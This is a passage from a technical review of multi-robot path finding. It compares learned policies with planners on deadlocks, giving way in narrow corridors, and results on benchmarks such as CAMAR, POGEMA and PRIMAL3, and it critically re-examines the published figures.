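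The test supports the first explanation better than the second. Separate critics have the same long input as the shared one, so a shorter input can't be why MASAC improved. Eight critics do have more capacity than one, which may account for part of the gain. MADDPG failed either way, so its results don't help decide between the explanations. Pshenitsyn and colleagues also write that MASAC with separate critics is still worse than ISAC, but their own figures show that it is better on both success and reward.

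Averaging rewards helps agents learn to give way, because B's critic then counts A's earlier arrival as a gain. But the effect on performance may be small. In MEAL, agents scored 0.90 with a shared reward and 0.84 with rewards only for their own actions, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

### A corridor where only one agent can make room

In CAMAR's give-way task, two agents of different sizes have to pass each other in a narrow corridor with a chamber in the middle. Only the smaller agent fits into the chamber, so the larger one has to wait until the smaller one is out of the way. Their sizes determine the right role for each from the start, but an agent doesn't observe its own size. It observes only directions to its goal and nearby objects.

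Giving each agent its own policy helped IPPO. One network could specialise in using the chamber and the other in waiting. MAPPO failed with separate policies. Pshenitsyn and colleagues think its centralised critic probably struggled with a large and diverse input. This explanation seems less convincing here than in the test with 8 agents, because the critic only has to combine information from two agents.

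If each agent has a separate policy, its network learns only from that agent's experience. A warehouse that adds a robot would also need to train another network or choose an existing one to copy.

### Deadlock in a shared kitchen

Trained agents can deadlock even if they observe everything and receive no penalty for contact, as in the standard version of MEAL, where a move into an occupied cell has no effect. Tomilin and colleagues describe one agent trying to put an onion into a pot while another stands in the cell it needs and can't or doesn't step aside. Both agents stay stuck until one happens to make a random move or the run ends. The researchers saw this repeatedly, more often in narrow layouts, but did not count the cases.

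One explanation for the deadlocks is that the agents had no mechanism for yielding or negotiating over shared space. They could already see the whole kitchen and received rewards for intermediate steps, so better sensors or more frequent rewards might not prevent such deadlocks.

Crowding also lowered scores. In medium-sized kitchens, the score rose from 0.97 with one agent to 1.43 with three, then fell to 0.86 with four. Forgetting of earlier kitchens increased sharply with the fourth agent and accounts for part of that fall.

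### Penalising deadlock directly

de Klerk (2025), in *Mitigating dead- and live-locks in Machine Learning-based Multi-Agent Path Finding*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested whether simple additions could reduce deadlocks and livelocks in an existing policy. The policy, called DCC, works on grids. Each agent observes a square of 9 by 9 cells, including which moves would bring it closer to its goal, and asks a neighbour for information if that neighbour's presence would change its action. (PRIMAL3 also uses communication, together with guidance from an expert planner.)

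DCC's reward subtracts 0.075 points for every step an agent spends off its goal and 0.5 for a collision, and adds 3 for finishing. An agent that stood outside a corridor for 100 steps would lose 7.5 points, whereas in CAMAR it would lose none. De Klerk nevertheless found frequent locks (deadlocks and livelocks). An agent counts as locked after three collisions in a row, ten steps of waiting away from its goal, or three repetitions of the same loop.

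De Klerk tried four remedies:

- **Lock penalties** subtract another 0.1 points for each step in a deadlock and 0.05 for each step in a livelock during training.
- **Targeted training** saves situations in which agents locked and mixes them into later training.
- **Targeted fine-tuning** takes a finished policy and trains it further on such situations.
- **Phantom obstacles** need no training. When an agent locks, the software adds an obstacle to that agent's observation for a few steps, usually where it was trying to go or where another agent stands.

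The tests covered up to 256 agents on maps up to 160 cells wide, with and without obstacles. Here the success rate is the share of runs in which all agents reached their goals within the step limit.

| Version | Success rate | Locks per step |
|---|---|---|
| DCC, retrained | 91.0% | 0.312 |
| With lock penalties | 82.4% | 0.137 |
| With targeted training | 88.5% | 0.914 |
| With targeted fine-tuning | 84.9% | 0.419 |
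| With phantom obstacles | 92.6% | 0.234 |
| With lock penalties and phantom obstacles | 82.7% | 0.106 |
| With all four | 51.4% | 0.963 |

Lock penalties cut the number of locks by more than half, but more runs failed. De Klerk suspects that the penalties were so high that agents learned to wander instead of locking, which fits with their longer paths.

The definition of a lock may have contributed. After ten steps of waiting, an agent loses 0.175 points for another step of waiting but only 0.075 for a step of aimless movement. An agent that correctly gives way at a 20-cell corridor may have to wait about 20 steps, so the penalty would discourage giving way there.

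Training on locked situations didn't help either. Targeted training almost tripled the number of locks. De Klerk thinks fine-tuning failed because it made the policy forget some of its earlier training, since the saved situations involved up to 32 agents and the original training no more than 16.

Only phantom obstacles raised the success rate when used alone, but the gain was small. The weights published by DCC's developers reached a 92.0% success rate with 0.225 locks per step and no phantom obstacles, so two training runs of the same policy can differ by almost as much as this gain.

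If two agents face each other in a one-lane corridor and both lock, each gets a phantom obstacle in the other's cell. Both may then back off and meet again, as can happen under other rules that treat both agents the same way. De Klerk's maps of where locks occurred show that phantom obstacles made the trouble spots less severe but mostly did not move them. These spots were often at gaps in long walls and in long corridors.

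## Independent planners and learned policies compared in continuous space

The main CAMAR experiment (Pshenitsyn and colleagues, first published August 2025) compares independent planners and learned policies controlling the same disk-shaped agents on the same maps. The best learned policy gets more agents to their goals than the best planner where obstacles are few, but the planner does better in mazes, even though it ignores other agents.

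### Maps, methods and training

The experiment uses two types of map, random grids and mazes. The random grids have 20 by 20 cells, and obstacles fill 0%, 5% or 15% of them. The mazes consist of rooms and corridors, and a "connection probability" controls how many links connect the rooms. At 1.0 the maze is fully connected, while at 0.65 and 0.4 it has more isolated areas and bottlenecks. Each setting is tested with 8 agents and with 32, which gives six versions of each map type. A run lasts 160 steps, and every task consists of 1,000 runs.

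Even the densest random grid has only 60 obstacles on 400 cells, so the mazes are the better test of narrow spaces. If the experiment used the default sizes in CAMAR's software, a one-cell maze corridor is about two agents wide, so two agents could pass only by touching each other and the walls.

The methods differ in what they can observe:

| Methods | Walls | Other agents | Extra information in training |
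|---|---|---|---|
| RRT+PD, RRT*+PD | Whole map | None | No training |
| IPPO, IDDPG, ISAC | Nearby | Nearby | None |
| MAPPO, MADDPG, MASAC | Nearby | Nearby | All agents' observations, for the critic |
| Hybrids, such as RRT*+IPPO | Nearby, plus sampled routes to the goal | Nearby | Same as the policy they build on |

An agent under a learned policy receives the direction of its goal and a vector to each nearby object. The published formula makes no distinction between other agents and the small circles that form the walls, so a single observation doesn't show which objects might move. In code examples by Pshenitsyn and colleagues, an agent detects objects up to 0.25 units from its edge (two and a half times the default agent's diameter) and keeps only the ten nearest.

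In the hybrids, RRT* samples paths between the agent and its goal at the start of each run. The policy also receives these paths and their estimated costs as input, both in training and in the tests. The costs approximate the distance to the goal around the walls. RRT* estimates them from the map alone, so they don't account for other agents.

Each learned method was trained separately on each of the 12 maps. IPPO and MAPPO were trained for 20 million steps per map, and the four off-policy methods for 2 million.

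Most of the tests probably took place on unfamiliar maps. CAMAR's medium evaluation tier tests every trained model on all 12 maps, and the experiment's 5,184 tasks fit this design. Training 12 learned methods (six policies and six hybrids) three times on each of 12 maps produces 432 models, and testing each model on all 12 maps makes 5,184 tasks. Pshenitsyn and colleagues report 532 models, which doesn't fit and may be a misprint.

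If the published scores pool all these tests, only one test in twelve ran a policy on the map it trained on. Half of the policies counted in each maze score would have trained only on random grids. The planners don't have this disadvantage, because they compute new paths for every run.

### The planner overtakes in mazes

The next table shows the main results. Success is the share of agents on their goals at the last step, and flowtime is best read as a sum over agents.

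| Method | Random grids: success | Flowtime | Coordination | Mazes: success | Flowtime | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 0.830 | 984 | 1.000 | 0.568 | 1,484 | 1.000 |
| IPPO | 0.410 | 1,695 | 1.000 | 0.213 | 2,104 | 1.000 |
| MASAC | 0.281 | 1,843 | 0.856 | 0.105 | 2,098 | 0.781 |
| RRT*+PD | 0.678 | 2,010 | 0.997 | 0.692 | 1,807 | 0.971 |
| RRT+PD | 0.413 | 2,440 | 0.788 | 0.528 | 2,049 | 0.558 |
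| RRT*+IPPO | 0.420 | 1,426 | 1.000 | 0.511 | 1,316 | 0.999 |
| RRT*+MAPPO | 0.828 | 971 | 1.000 | 0.556 | 1,326 | 0.999 |

MAPPO scores higher than RRT*+PD on random grids (0.830 to 0.678) but lower in mazes (0.568 to 0.692). The 95% confidence intervals on these four scores are no wider than ±0.004, so chance variation in starts and goals does not explain the reversal.

The planner hardly improves from one type of map to the other. The order changes because MAPPO gets much worse in mazes, as do all the other learned policies without route information. Pshenitsyn and colleagues attribute this decline to narrow passages, which make rewards sparse. The policies' short view and the unfamiliar maps may also contribute.

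MAPPO also has the lower flowtime on both types of map. The gap is large on random grids, where MAPPO's agents are probably faster. If the average team has 20 agents and each agent off its goal at the end counts for 160 steps, the agents that finished took roughly 27 steps under MAPPO and 72 under RRT*+PD.

The maze flowtimes are weaker evidence. By the same calculation, MAPPO's unfinished agents account for 1,382 of its 1,484 steps, which leaves an implausible 9 steps for each agent that finished. For RRT*+IPPO, the 49% of agents that were off their goals would account for 1,565 steps, which is impossible because its entire flowtime is 1,316. Some of these agents may have reached their goals earlier and left again.

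The averaging could also produce such figures. With flowtimes summed over agents, the results that the interquartile mean leaves out come mostly from teams of 8 at the low end and from teams of 32 at the high end. The following example compares two methods whose agents both take 100 steps on average:

| Steps per agent | 8 agents, easy map | 8 agents, hard map | 32 agents, easy map | 32 agents, hard map | Interquartile mean |
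|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on both maps | 800 | 800 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 2,000 |
| 60 on the easy map, 140 on the hard one | 480 | 1,120 | 1,920 | 4,480 | 1,520 |

The method with uneven results appears 24% faster than the one with steady results. MAPPO's flowtime in mazes is 18% lower than the planner's, so averaging could account for the whole difference if MAPPO's results vary more from map to map. Reporting flowtime per agent separately for each team size would avoid the problem.

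### Why a third of the planner's agents fail

Collisions are too rare to explain most of RRT*+PD's failures, even though the planner ignores other agents. Pshenitsyn and colleagues observe that its agents sometimes collide in narrow areas, and they attribute its lower coordination score to these collisions.

On random grids, about 10 agents in a team of 32 end the run off their goals, and the run has about 15 collisions, counting one per step for each agent in contact. In mazes, about 10 agents also end off their goals, but there are 148 collisions. Two agents pressed against each other from step 60 until the end would alone produce 200, so a maze run averages less than one such standoff, unless the interquartile mean left out the maps where standoffs were common.

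The planner's success rate is also about the same on both types of map, although a third of the random grids have no obstacles, which suggests that its failures have little to do with corridors. Its agents may be too slow. On random grids they seem to need nearly three times as long as MAPPO's agents. Their paths are unlikely to be three times as long on such open maps, so the PD controller is a more likely cause.

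An agent might also fail because it stops just outside its small goal circle, or because RRT* doesn't find a path in its 3,000 iterations. Pshenitsyn and colleagues don't report how often either happened. Longer runs would show how many agents were only late, and runs with a single agent would show how many fail even when no other agents are present.

If most of the missing agents are late because of a sluggish controller, a better one could raise the planner's success rate well above 0.692 in mazes, and perhaps above MAPPO's on random grids. The planner would then lead MAPPO on both types of map, leaving no reversal to explain. But faster agents might collide harder and more often, so the gain is not certain.

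### Which policies avoid contact

Pshenitsyn and colleagues see a trade-off in these results. In their reading, planners solve complex tasks more reliably, while learned policies handle coordination better. The claim about planners fits the mazes as far as RRT*+PD is concerned, but RRT+PD has a lower success rate there than MAPPO (0.528 against 0.568). The claim about coordination depends even more on which policy one picks, as the maze results show:

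| Method | Coordination score | Agents in contact at any moment, out of 32 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 1.000 | About 0 | 0.568 |
| ISAC | 1.000 | About 0 | 0.047 |
| IDDPG | 0.996 | 0.1 | 0.167 |
| RRT*+PD | 0.971 | 0.9 | 0.692 |
| MADDPG | 0.854 | 4.7 | 0.027 |
| MASAC | 0.781 | 7.0 | 0.105 |
| RRT+PD | 0.558 | 14.1 | 0.528 |

MASAC and MADDPG have worse coordination scores than RRT*+PD, which plans each agent's path without accounting for the other agents. The same is true on random grids, where MASAC scores 0.856 and MADDPG 0.913, against 0.997 for RRT*+PD. So learning alone doesn't make agents avoid contact, even with a centralised critic, which both methods use.

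One possible reason is that all agents share a critic in these two methods. The critic learns to predict the average reward, which one agent's contact hardly changes. In the separate test with 8 agents, MASAC's coordination score rose from 0.996 to 1.000 when each agent had its own critic. This fits the explanation, but the difference is small.

ISAC's perfect score means little because so few of its agents reach their goals. MAPPO is more impressive because it combines almost no contact with the highest success rate on random grids, and it still gets more than half of its agents to their goals in mazes.

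Yet the score doesn't establish that MAPPO's agents take turns at narrow passages. In mazes, 43% of them fail without touching anything, and the results don't show whether they are waiting face to face in corridors, wandering in dead ends or heading for their goals too late. In CAMAR's give-way task, where two agents have to take turns in one corridor, MAPPO scored only 0.5. The evidence shows that MAPPO avoids contact better than the planners do, but not that it coordinates better.

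### Two planners with the same blind spot

Coordination scores depend on more than how well a method takes other agents into account. Neither RRT+PD nor RRT*+PD has any information about other agents, but RRT+PD scores 0.558 in mazes and 0.788 on random grids, while RRT*+PD scores 0.971 and 0.997. For a team of 32, these scores mean 15 times as many collisions with RRT+PD as with RRT*+PD in mazes and about 70 times as many on random grids.

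RRT's longer paths probably don't explain a 15-fold increase in encounters, because an agent that travels twice as far should have only about twice as many. RRT's flowtime is also just 13% higher in mazes and 21% higher on random grids, which suggests only a modest difference in travel time.

RRT's jagged paths are therefore a likely cause. If wall contacts count as collisions, an agent that overshoots a sharp turn and catches on a corner could add many. Overshooting could also cause more contact between agents, since a swerving agent takes up more of the corridor.

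Smoothing RRT's paths before the controller follows them would test this directly. If the coordination score then came close to 0.971, the jaggedness would be the cause.

The maze scores of RRT and RRT* differ by 0.413, although neither planner takes the other agents into account. The scores of the planner RRT*+PD and the learned policy MAPPO differ by only 0.029, a gap that could come from path following alone.

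### Giving a policy the planner's routes

The hybrids add RRT* routes to address the learned policies' most obvious weakness, their inability to plan a route through a maze. In mazes, the routes raise IPPO's success rate from 0.213 to 0.511, the largest change that any hybrid shows. On random grids, it rises only from 0.410 to 0.420. Pshenitsyn and colleagues report only small gains or similar performance from adding the routes, which is a fair description of most hybrids but not of RRT*+IPPO.

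This difference between the maps makes sense because the straight line to the goal is usually a good guide where obstacles are few but often misleading in a maze. The sampled paths help the policy choose where to turn, and their costs help the critic predict which positions are actually close to the goal. Since the hybrid receives both, the results don't show which matters more. Giving the costs only to the critic would help test this.

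MAPPO's success rate instead falls slightly, from 0.568 to 0.556 in mazes and from 0.830 to 0.828 on random grids. Pshenitsyn and colleagues suggest that the observation may have become too large for the simple policy network. But IPPO's policy network receives the same additional input and improves greatly, so input size can't be the whole explanation.

The critic is a better candidate. In MAPPO it takes in the observations of all agents, so the route information enlarges its input many times over. The four off-policy hybrids give some support to this idea:

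| Policy | Critic's input | Random grids: alone | With RRT* routes | Mazes: alone | With RRT* routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDDPG | One agent | 0.335 | 0.280 | 0.167 | 0.189 |
| ISAC | One agent | 0.115 | 0.143 | 0.047 | 0.058 |
| MADDPG | All agents | 0.041 | 0.037 | 0.027 | 0.037 |
| MASAC | All agents | 0.281 | 0.054 | 0.105 | 0.034 |

In mazes, all three methods whose critic receives one agent's observation improve when given the routes, though IDDPG and ISAC improve only slightly. Of the three with a centralised critic, MAPPO and MASAC get worse, and MADDPG gains 0.010 from a base near zero. MASAC's collapse is the clearest sign that additional input can do harm. Its coordination score nevertheless rises, from 0.856 to 1.000 on random grids, probably because its agents seldom get far enough to meet.

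RRT*+IDDPG has a higher success rate and a lower flowtime than IDDPG alone only in mazes. On random grids, the success rate falls from 0.335 to 0.280 and flowtime rises from 1,851 to 2,181. Pshenitsyn and colleagues nonetheless write that the hybrid is better on both measures, and the conference version still describes a slight improvement. An improvement limited to mazes fits the results of the other hybrids better, since the planned routes mainly help where walls make the straight line misleading.

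MAPPO may also have failed to progress because its remaining maze failures come mostly from agents blocking each other. A route that ignores other agents wouldn't help with this, and it might make things worse, because the estimated cost to the goal rises when an agent backs out to give way.

RRT*+PD, which only follows such a path, gets 69% of agents to their goals in mazes, while the hybrids RRT*+IPPO and RRT*+MAPPO get no more than 56% there. The hybrids have far less contact, but they would have a higher success rate if they had learned to follow the route as well as RRT*+PD does. Either the networks don't make full use of the routes, or they make less progress because they avoid contact. The second explanation is plausible because contact is penalized.

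### What the experiment can't settle

The most important omission is a joint planner with access to the whole map and the other agents' positions. Without its result, readers cannot tell whether 0.692 is poor for these mazes or close to the best any method could achieve in 160 steps.

The unequal access to the map also makes it hard to draw general conclusions about planning and learning. MAPPO's lower score in mazes could mean that learned policies are bad at long detours, or only that these policies couldn't see far enough. The jump from IPPO to RRT*+IPPO shows that route information can greatly improve the results of the same learning method. Giving the policy the whole map, or limiting the planner to what an agent can observe, would make the comparison fairer.

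Unequal training budgets mainly complicate comparisons among the policies. IPPO and MAPPO had ten times as many steps as the off-policy methods, although off-policy methods learn more from each step. Pshenitsyn and colleagues report that MASAC, IDDPG and ISAC levelled off within their 2 million steps and that MADDPG never exceeded a success rate of 0.15, so more training of the same kind may not have helped these methods much. IPPO was still improving when its training ended and would probably have scored higher with more training.

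MASAC may cope worse with maps it has not trained on. IPPO stayed slightly below MASAC on the learning curves during training, but is well ahead of it in the final results on both types of map. MAPPO shows no sign of the same weakness. Its curve rose above 0.60 after about 3 million steps and then stayed stable, and its two final scores average 0.70. These comparisons are only approximate because the curves use ordinary means and the final scores use interquartile means.

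The published scores pool all six mazes, so they can't be used to tell whether RRT*+PD fails because of oncoming agents or because its controller is too slow. For narrow passages, the most useful numbers would be separate results for each connection probability and team size. If oncoming agents are the cause, the success rate should fall sharply between 8 and 32 agents, most of all in the mazes with few connections. If the controller is too slow, team size should make little difference. All the agents in the main experiment move under a force that can point in any direction. Robots that have to turn before they drive might find it harder to back out of a corridor.

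No later study appears to have reported results on CAMAR, so the evidence for the reversal comes from one team. The March 2026 conference paper has the same main results as the 2025 version. *GRACE* (2026), a newer multi-robot simulator and benchmark, covers grids, networks of fixed routes and continuous space, so it would be well suited to repeating the comparison with a joint planner included.

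## Learned policies against joint planners in grid mazes

CAMAR's comparison doesn't include a joint planner, so it can't show how much better the agents could have done. Grid studies usually include one. Skrynnik and colleagues ran learned policies and the joint planner LaCAM on the same POGEMA maps, and LaCAM performed much better. Learned policies have since narrowed the gap considerably, though less in crowded mazes than on open maps.

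### POGEMA's puzzles

POGEMA's standard test has 3,376 problems. Apart from 80 runs with a single agent on large city maps, they are divided as follows:

| Map set | Size in cells | Agents | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 5×5 | 2 to 4 | 128 |
| Mazes | 17×17 to 21×21 | 8 to 64 | 128 |
| Random obstacles | 17×17 to 21×21 | 8 to 64 | 128 |
| Warehouse | 33×46 | 32 to 192 | 128 |
| City tiles | 64×64 | 64 to 256 | 256 |

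The mazes have long corridors one cell wide. The puzzles are the small hand-made maps that POGEMA uses to compute its cooperation score, and they most directly test whether agents give way to each other. The success rate here is the share of runs in which all agents reach their goals.

| Method | Type | Success rate | Flowtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaCAM | Joint planner | 100% | 20.8 |
| SCRIMP | Policy for path finding | 85% | 77.9 |
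| DCC | Policy for path finding | 74% | 93.5 |
| QPLEX | General multi-agent learning | 51% | 234.8 |
| IQL | General multi-agent learning | 47% | 250.0 |
| VDN | General multi-agent learning | 45% | 242.4 |
| MAMBA | General multi-agent learning | 40% | 173.6 |
| QMIX | General multi-agent learning | 35% | 253.3 |

Skrynnik and colleagues write that QMIX cooperates best among the five general methods, but their own figures put it last on both measures.

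SCRIMP's flowtime is nearly four times LaCAM's, but failed runs, rather than long detours, could explain almost all of the difference. An unfinished agent counts as 128 steps and the average puzzle has three agents, so a run in which no agent arrives has an average flowtime of 384. If SCRIMP failed completely in 15% of runs and matched LaCAM in the rest, its flowtime would be 75. MAMBA's flowtime is too low for it to have failed completely in 60% of runs, so some of its agents must arrive even when the team fails.

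SCRIMP and DCC both let agents exchange messages. In SCRIMP, each agent's network combines messages from neighbouring agents with its own observations. DCC's agents request messages from only selected neighbours. Messages can make up for a limited view, since an agent leaving a corridor could report that another is behind it. Skrynnik and colleagues attribute DCC's low number of collisions to communication.

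It is harder to tell how much communication helps agents give way. SCRIMP's built-in tie-breaking may account for part of its lead in the puzzles. MAMBA's agents also communicate but solved only 40% of the puzzles. SCRIMP also does badly when an agent has no others to communicate with. A single SCRIMP agent on a large city map needed 756 steps on average, compared with 190 for DCC and 180 for LaCAM.

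Access to the whole map doesn't seem to be enough for a learned policy to match a joint planner either. The network by Tang and colleagues, which takes the entire map as input, outscored most other learned methods on five of POGEMA's six scores. The exception was cooperation, though that score comes from 5×5 puzzles, which are very different from the 32×32 mazes the network trained on. It remained well behind LaCAM on the scores based on flowtime.

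### Policies that imitate a planner

*MAPF-GPT* (2024) presents a policy trained purely to imitate expert solutions. Even a version with 2 million parameters clearly outperformed earlier learned methods. The largest version has 85 million parameters, and its agents don't communicate.

*Pairwise is Not Enough* (Jain, Okumura and colleagues, 2026) introduced HMAGAT, which has about 1 million parameters. It learned from 21,000 problems, compared with 3.75 million for MAPF-GPT. Both models learned from solutions generated by LaCAM3, a refined version of LaCAM.

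HMAGAT mainly changes how an agent weighs information from its neighbours. In earlier networks of this kind, an agent gives its neighbours weights that add up to 1, so every additional neighbour, even an irrelevant one, takes weight from the rest. HMAGAT divides the map into overlapping regions, combines the agents in each region into one summary, and weighs the summaries. Adding agents to an irrelevant region changes that region's summary but doesn't necessarily increase the summary's weight.

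Jain and colleagues added four agents to a part of the map that didn't matter to the agent they were studying. The weight on the agent directly in its way fell from 0.19 to 0.14 in the older type of network, but rose from 0.49 to 0.56 with regional summaries.

To isolate the effect on success, they changed only this part of the network and ran both versions on their most crowded maps. In a dense warehouse, the share of runs in which all agents arrived rose from 2.3% to 39.8%. In dense mazes, it rose only from 72.7% to 75.8%, or from 93 to 97 of 128 runs, which could easily be chance. Flowtime in the mazes improved more clearly, falling from 2.07 to 1.79 times that of LaCAM3. With further training and other additions, HMAGAT's flowtime fell to 1.27 times that of LaCAM3, but its success rate in the dense mazes was still only 73.4%.

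Jain and colleagues also examined how HMAGAT fails in runs with 128 agents on a map of small rooms. On average, 97.3% of agents were on their goals at the end of a failed run, so only three or four were not. Of the agents not on their goals, 90% had reached them earlier and then had to move again.

| State of the missing agents | Test | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | No movement in the last five actions | 3.4% |
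| Livelock | Back and forth at least three times before the end | 46.4% |
| Out of time | All others | 50.2% |

All the livelocks were between two cells. An agent circling through a longer loop would be counted as "out of time", so that group may include more than late agents.

### How PRIMAL3 represents a bottleneck

PRIMAL3, from August 2026, gives its agents explicit information about bottlenecks. It first runs A* for each agent, ignoring the others, to get a reference path. It also marks cut points and dead ends on the map. Cut points are cells whose removal would disconnect the map, which MACGA calls separating cells. PRIMAL3 finds dead ends by starting at any cell with a single free neighbour and following the corridor back to the first junction.

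Each agent then receives seven numbers:

- whether its goal is a cut point
- how many cut points lie on its reference path
- how many other agents would be cut off from their goals if it stood on its own goal
- how many other agents' reference paths cross its current cell, counted only if its goal is a cut point
- its distance to the goal
- whether its goal is in a dead end
- whether it is in a dead end now

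Suppose the five-cell corridor is the only link between two rooms, and an agent's goal is cell 3. The agent can see from the first number that its goal is a cut point, and from the third how many agents still have to get past. So the agent could learn to let them through before stopping at its goal.

PRIMAL3 next compares the reference paths. When two paths cross a shared cell in the same direction, it raises the pair's score in a "following" graph. If the directions differ, or one of the agents is stationary there, it raises the pair's score in a "conflict" graph. Opposite directions add 1, other differences in direction add 0.5, and a stationary agent adds 5 because it may block the way permanently.

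PRIMAL3 gives less weight to shared cells that are further ahead. It multiplies the conflict value of a cell k steps ahead by 0.9^k and the following value by 0.5^k, so at ten steps a head-on conflict counts 0.35 and a shared direction counts 0.001. When agent A stands at the west mouth of the five-cell corridor and B at the east mouth, their paths share seven cells in opposite directions, so A's conflict score with B is 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9^6, or about 5.2.

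In each graph, an agent picks the partner with the highest score and keeps that partner until their paths no longer overlap. The network blends information from agents going the same way, so that a queue can move together. For agents in conflict, it also computes the difference between their features. The difference has opposite signs for the two agents, which can help a shared network make one go and the other wait. But if the agents are exact mirror images, their features are equal and the difference is zero.

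PRIMAL3 needs more information than the usual local view provides, because its features require the whole map and its graphs require other agents' paths. This makes it closer to a joint planner than most learned policies are, although its network still chooses actions one step at a time.

### When indecision is costly

An agent in open space has a goal five cells east and five cells north. While it still has to go both east and north, it can choose between them at random at every step, because either move brings it closer. It arrives after ten steps, the fewest possible.

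At a bottleneck, the right action for one agent depends on what the other does. Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Master-Mind*, trained several policies on a corridor with one side cell, where two agents have to swap ends. The training data contained two solutions, which differ in which agent gives way. At the point where both are still possible, one agent has to go and the other has to wait.

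Three policies, including HMAGAT, produced each of the four combinations of "go" and "wait" about a quarter of the time. About half of their joint actions were therefore wrong, as in the one-step game by Patil and colleagues, even though each agent had learned its part of the data correctly. Vyaltsev and colleagues prove that better training can't remove this error as long as each agent draws its action separately, because each agent goes half the time in the data and imitates it best by doing the same.

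The proposed remedy, DMM, has agents exchange tentative choices before they act. Each agent starts with a random preference and revises it after receiving its neighbours' preferences. The share of valid joint actions was 94.8% after four rounds and 99.9% after twelve. The method worked only if training kept feeding some of the expert's actions into the exchange. Without them, DMM was right only half the time, like the other methods.

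Giving way usually takes several correct actions in a row, which makes indecision even more harmful. If an agent has to back up three cells and chooses "back" with probability 0.5 at each step, it backs up all three without interruption only 12.5% of the time. At a probability of 0.9, it succeeds 73% of the time.

### A planner steps in during training

*PRIMAL3* measures indecision by entropy:

H = −Σ p(a) · ln p(a),

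where p(a) is the probability of action a and the sum runs over all five actions. H is 0 if one action is certain and 1.61 if all five are equally likely. An agent counts as uncertain above 0.464, which is the entropy when one action has probability 0.9 and the other four have 0.025 each. A 50:50 choice between "go" and "wait" has an entropy of 0.69. When only two actions are in play, the more likely one needs a probability of about 82% to stay below the threshold.

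Training has two phases. In the first, the agents learn by reinforcement learning alone, so that they acquire basic navigation. In the second, LaCAM3 helps as follows:

- During the early part of each run, LaCAM3 computes a joint plan at every step. Uncertain agents carry out LaCAM3's action, and the others carry out their own.
- At a fixed step later in the run, LaCAM3 plans once more, and all agents that haven't finished follow this plan to the end.
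- An additional imitation term trains the network towards LaCAM3's choices, with a target probability of 0.9 for the chosen action.

After training, the agents act without LaCAM3. The threshold doesn't depend on an agent's location, so it also triggers LaCAM3 when an agent in open space is undecided between two equally good directions. This uses extra computing time but does no other harm. At bottlenecks, LaCAM3 helps only if the agents' inputs show which of them should go first. If it sends the eastbound agent first in one run and the westbound agent first in another, and the inputs are otherwise alike, the network again learns a 50:50 choice.

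Experiments on 32×32 mazes with 64 agents show how much each part of PRIMAL3 contributes. All versions tested use a standard PIBT collision shield, and replacing it with PRIMAL3's own raises success further.

| Version | Runs in which all agents arrive |
|---|---|
| With LaCAM3 in training | 88.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 77.0% |
| … with the conflict graph only | 74.0% |
| … with the following graph only | 71.5% |
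| … with neither graph | 48.0% |
| … with neither graph nor the map features | 23.5% |

LaCAM3's help in training adds 11 percentage points. Communication adds more, and either graph alone provides most of the benefit of communication. *PRIMAL3* describes the conflict graph as slightly more important, but if each version had 200 runs, as in the main comparison, a lead of 2.5 points would be a difference of five runs.

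Looking ahead also raised the success rate. It was between 60.5% and 68% when only conflicts in the agent's current cell counted, and between 87% and 91% for most settings that included later conflicts.

### Results in mazes

The main comparison used 32×32 mazes with obstacles in 40 to 50% of cells, and 200 problems for each team size. PRIMAL3 got all agents to their goals in every run with 8 or 16 agents, in 97.5% of runs with 32, and in 93.5% with 64. These rates were higher than those of HMAGAT and MAPF-GPT. With 128 agents, PRIMAL3's rate dropped to about 50%, although nearly all agents still reached their goals. With 256 agents, HMAGAT did better than PRIMAL3, but every learned method had a low success rate.

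The 93.5% success rate may be slightly too high because it is the best result from a search over 121 combinations of the two discount factors. With 200 runs per combination, chance alone typically moves a success rate near 90% by about two points, and it likely raised the best of so many results.

The joint planners in the comparison were LaCAM, LaCAM3 and LNS2. LNS2 starts from paths that may collide and replans groups of agents until no collisions remain. LaCAM3 and LNS2 solved nearly all problems with up to 64 agents and outperformed the policies with larger teams. On maps with random obstacles, PRIMAL3 came much closer to them, succeeding in 92% of runs even with 300 agents, though LNS2 solved every problem.

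Even 256 agents fill only about half the free cells in these mazes. *Goal-Branching LaCAM* (2026) tests joint planners on maze and room maps of the same size, with 60 to 90% of the free cells occupied.

The planners had 30 seconds to compute a plan, while the policies had 512 steps to act. A planner that needed 40 seconds would therefore fail, even if its plan took only 100 steps. A policy would fail if its last agent arrived at step 520, even if no agent ever got stuck. At one second per step, 512 steps take more than eight minutes, so a planner with a 100-step plan could compute for several more minutes and still finish before a policy that used all its steps.

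### A comparison with longer limits

Vyaltsev and colleagues gave both sides more time, 600 seconds for planners and 5,000 steps for policies, and got a different ranking. They used 1,600 problems from 32 standard maps, with up to 8,000 agents. They left out one maze because no method had solved it in preliminary tests.

| Method | Type | Problems solved, out of 1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| DMM, larger version | Learned policy | 1,598 |
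| DMM, smaller version | Learned policy | 1,593 |
| HMAGAT | Learned policy | 1,576 |
| LG-LaCAM, a recent version of LaCAM | Joint planner | 1,569 |
| LNS2 | Joint planner | 1,411 |

HMAGAT, which trailed the planners in *PRIMAL3*'s mazes, is ahead of both here. It had almost ten times as many steps this time, which may have helped, since running out of steps was a common failure in Jain and colleagues' analysis. The maps and the version of LaCAM also differ. The policies also had centralised help from a collision shield and a rule against returning to an earlier configuration, so the result does not show that purely local decisions outperform joint planning.

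The planner, LG-LaCAM, usually found solutions with flowtimes close to the best, but some were much higher, particularly in mazes, rooms and game maps with narrow corridors. For 95% of the problems it solved, its flowtime was at most 64% above the best of any method, compared with 7.3% for the larger DMM.

### Shorter runs with fewer successes

On *PRIMAL3*'s maps with random obstacles and 250 or 300 agents, HMAGAT's runs were shorter on average than PRIMAL3's, but fewer of them succeeded. A run ends when all agents are on their goals or when the step limit is reached, so a failed run counts as 512 steps. Even so, a method that fails more often can have the shorter average, as this invented example shows:

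| | Success rate | Length of successful runs | Average length of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 80% | 150 steps | 222 steps |
| Method B | 95% | 220 steps | 235 steps |

Method B's agents may wait or take detours to avoid blocking others, adding more time to the easy runs than the additional successes save. *PRIMAL3* gives a similar explanation for its own longer runs.

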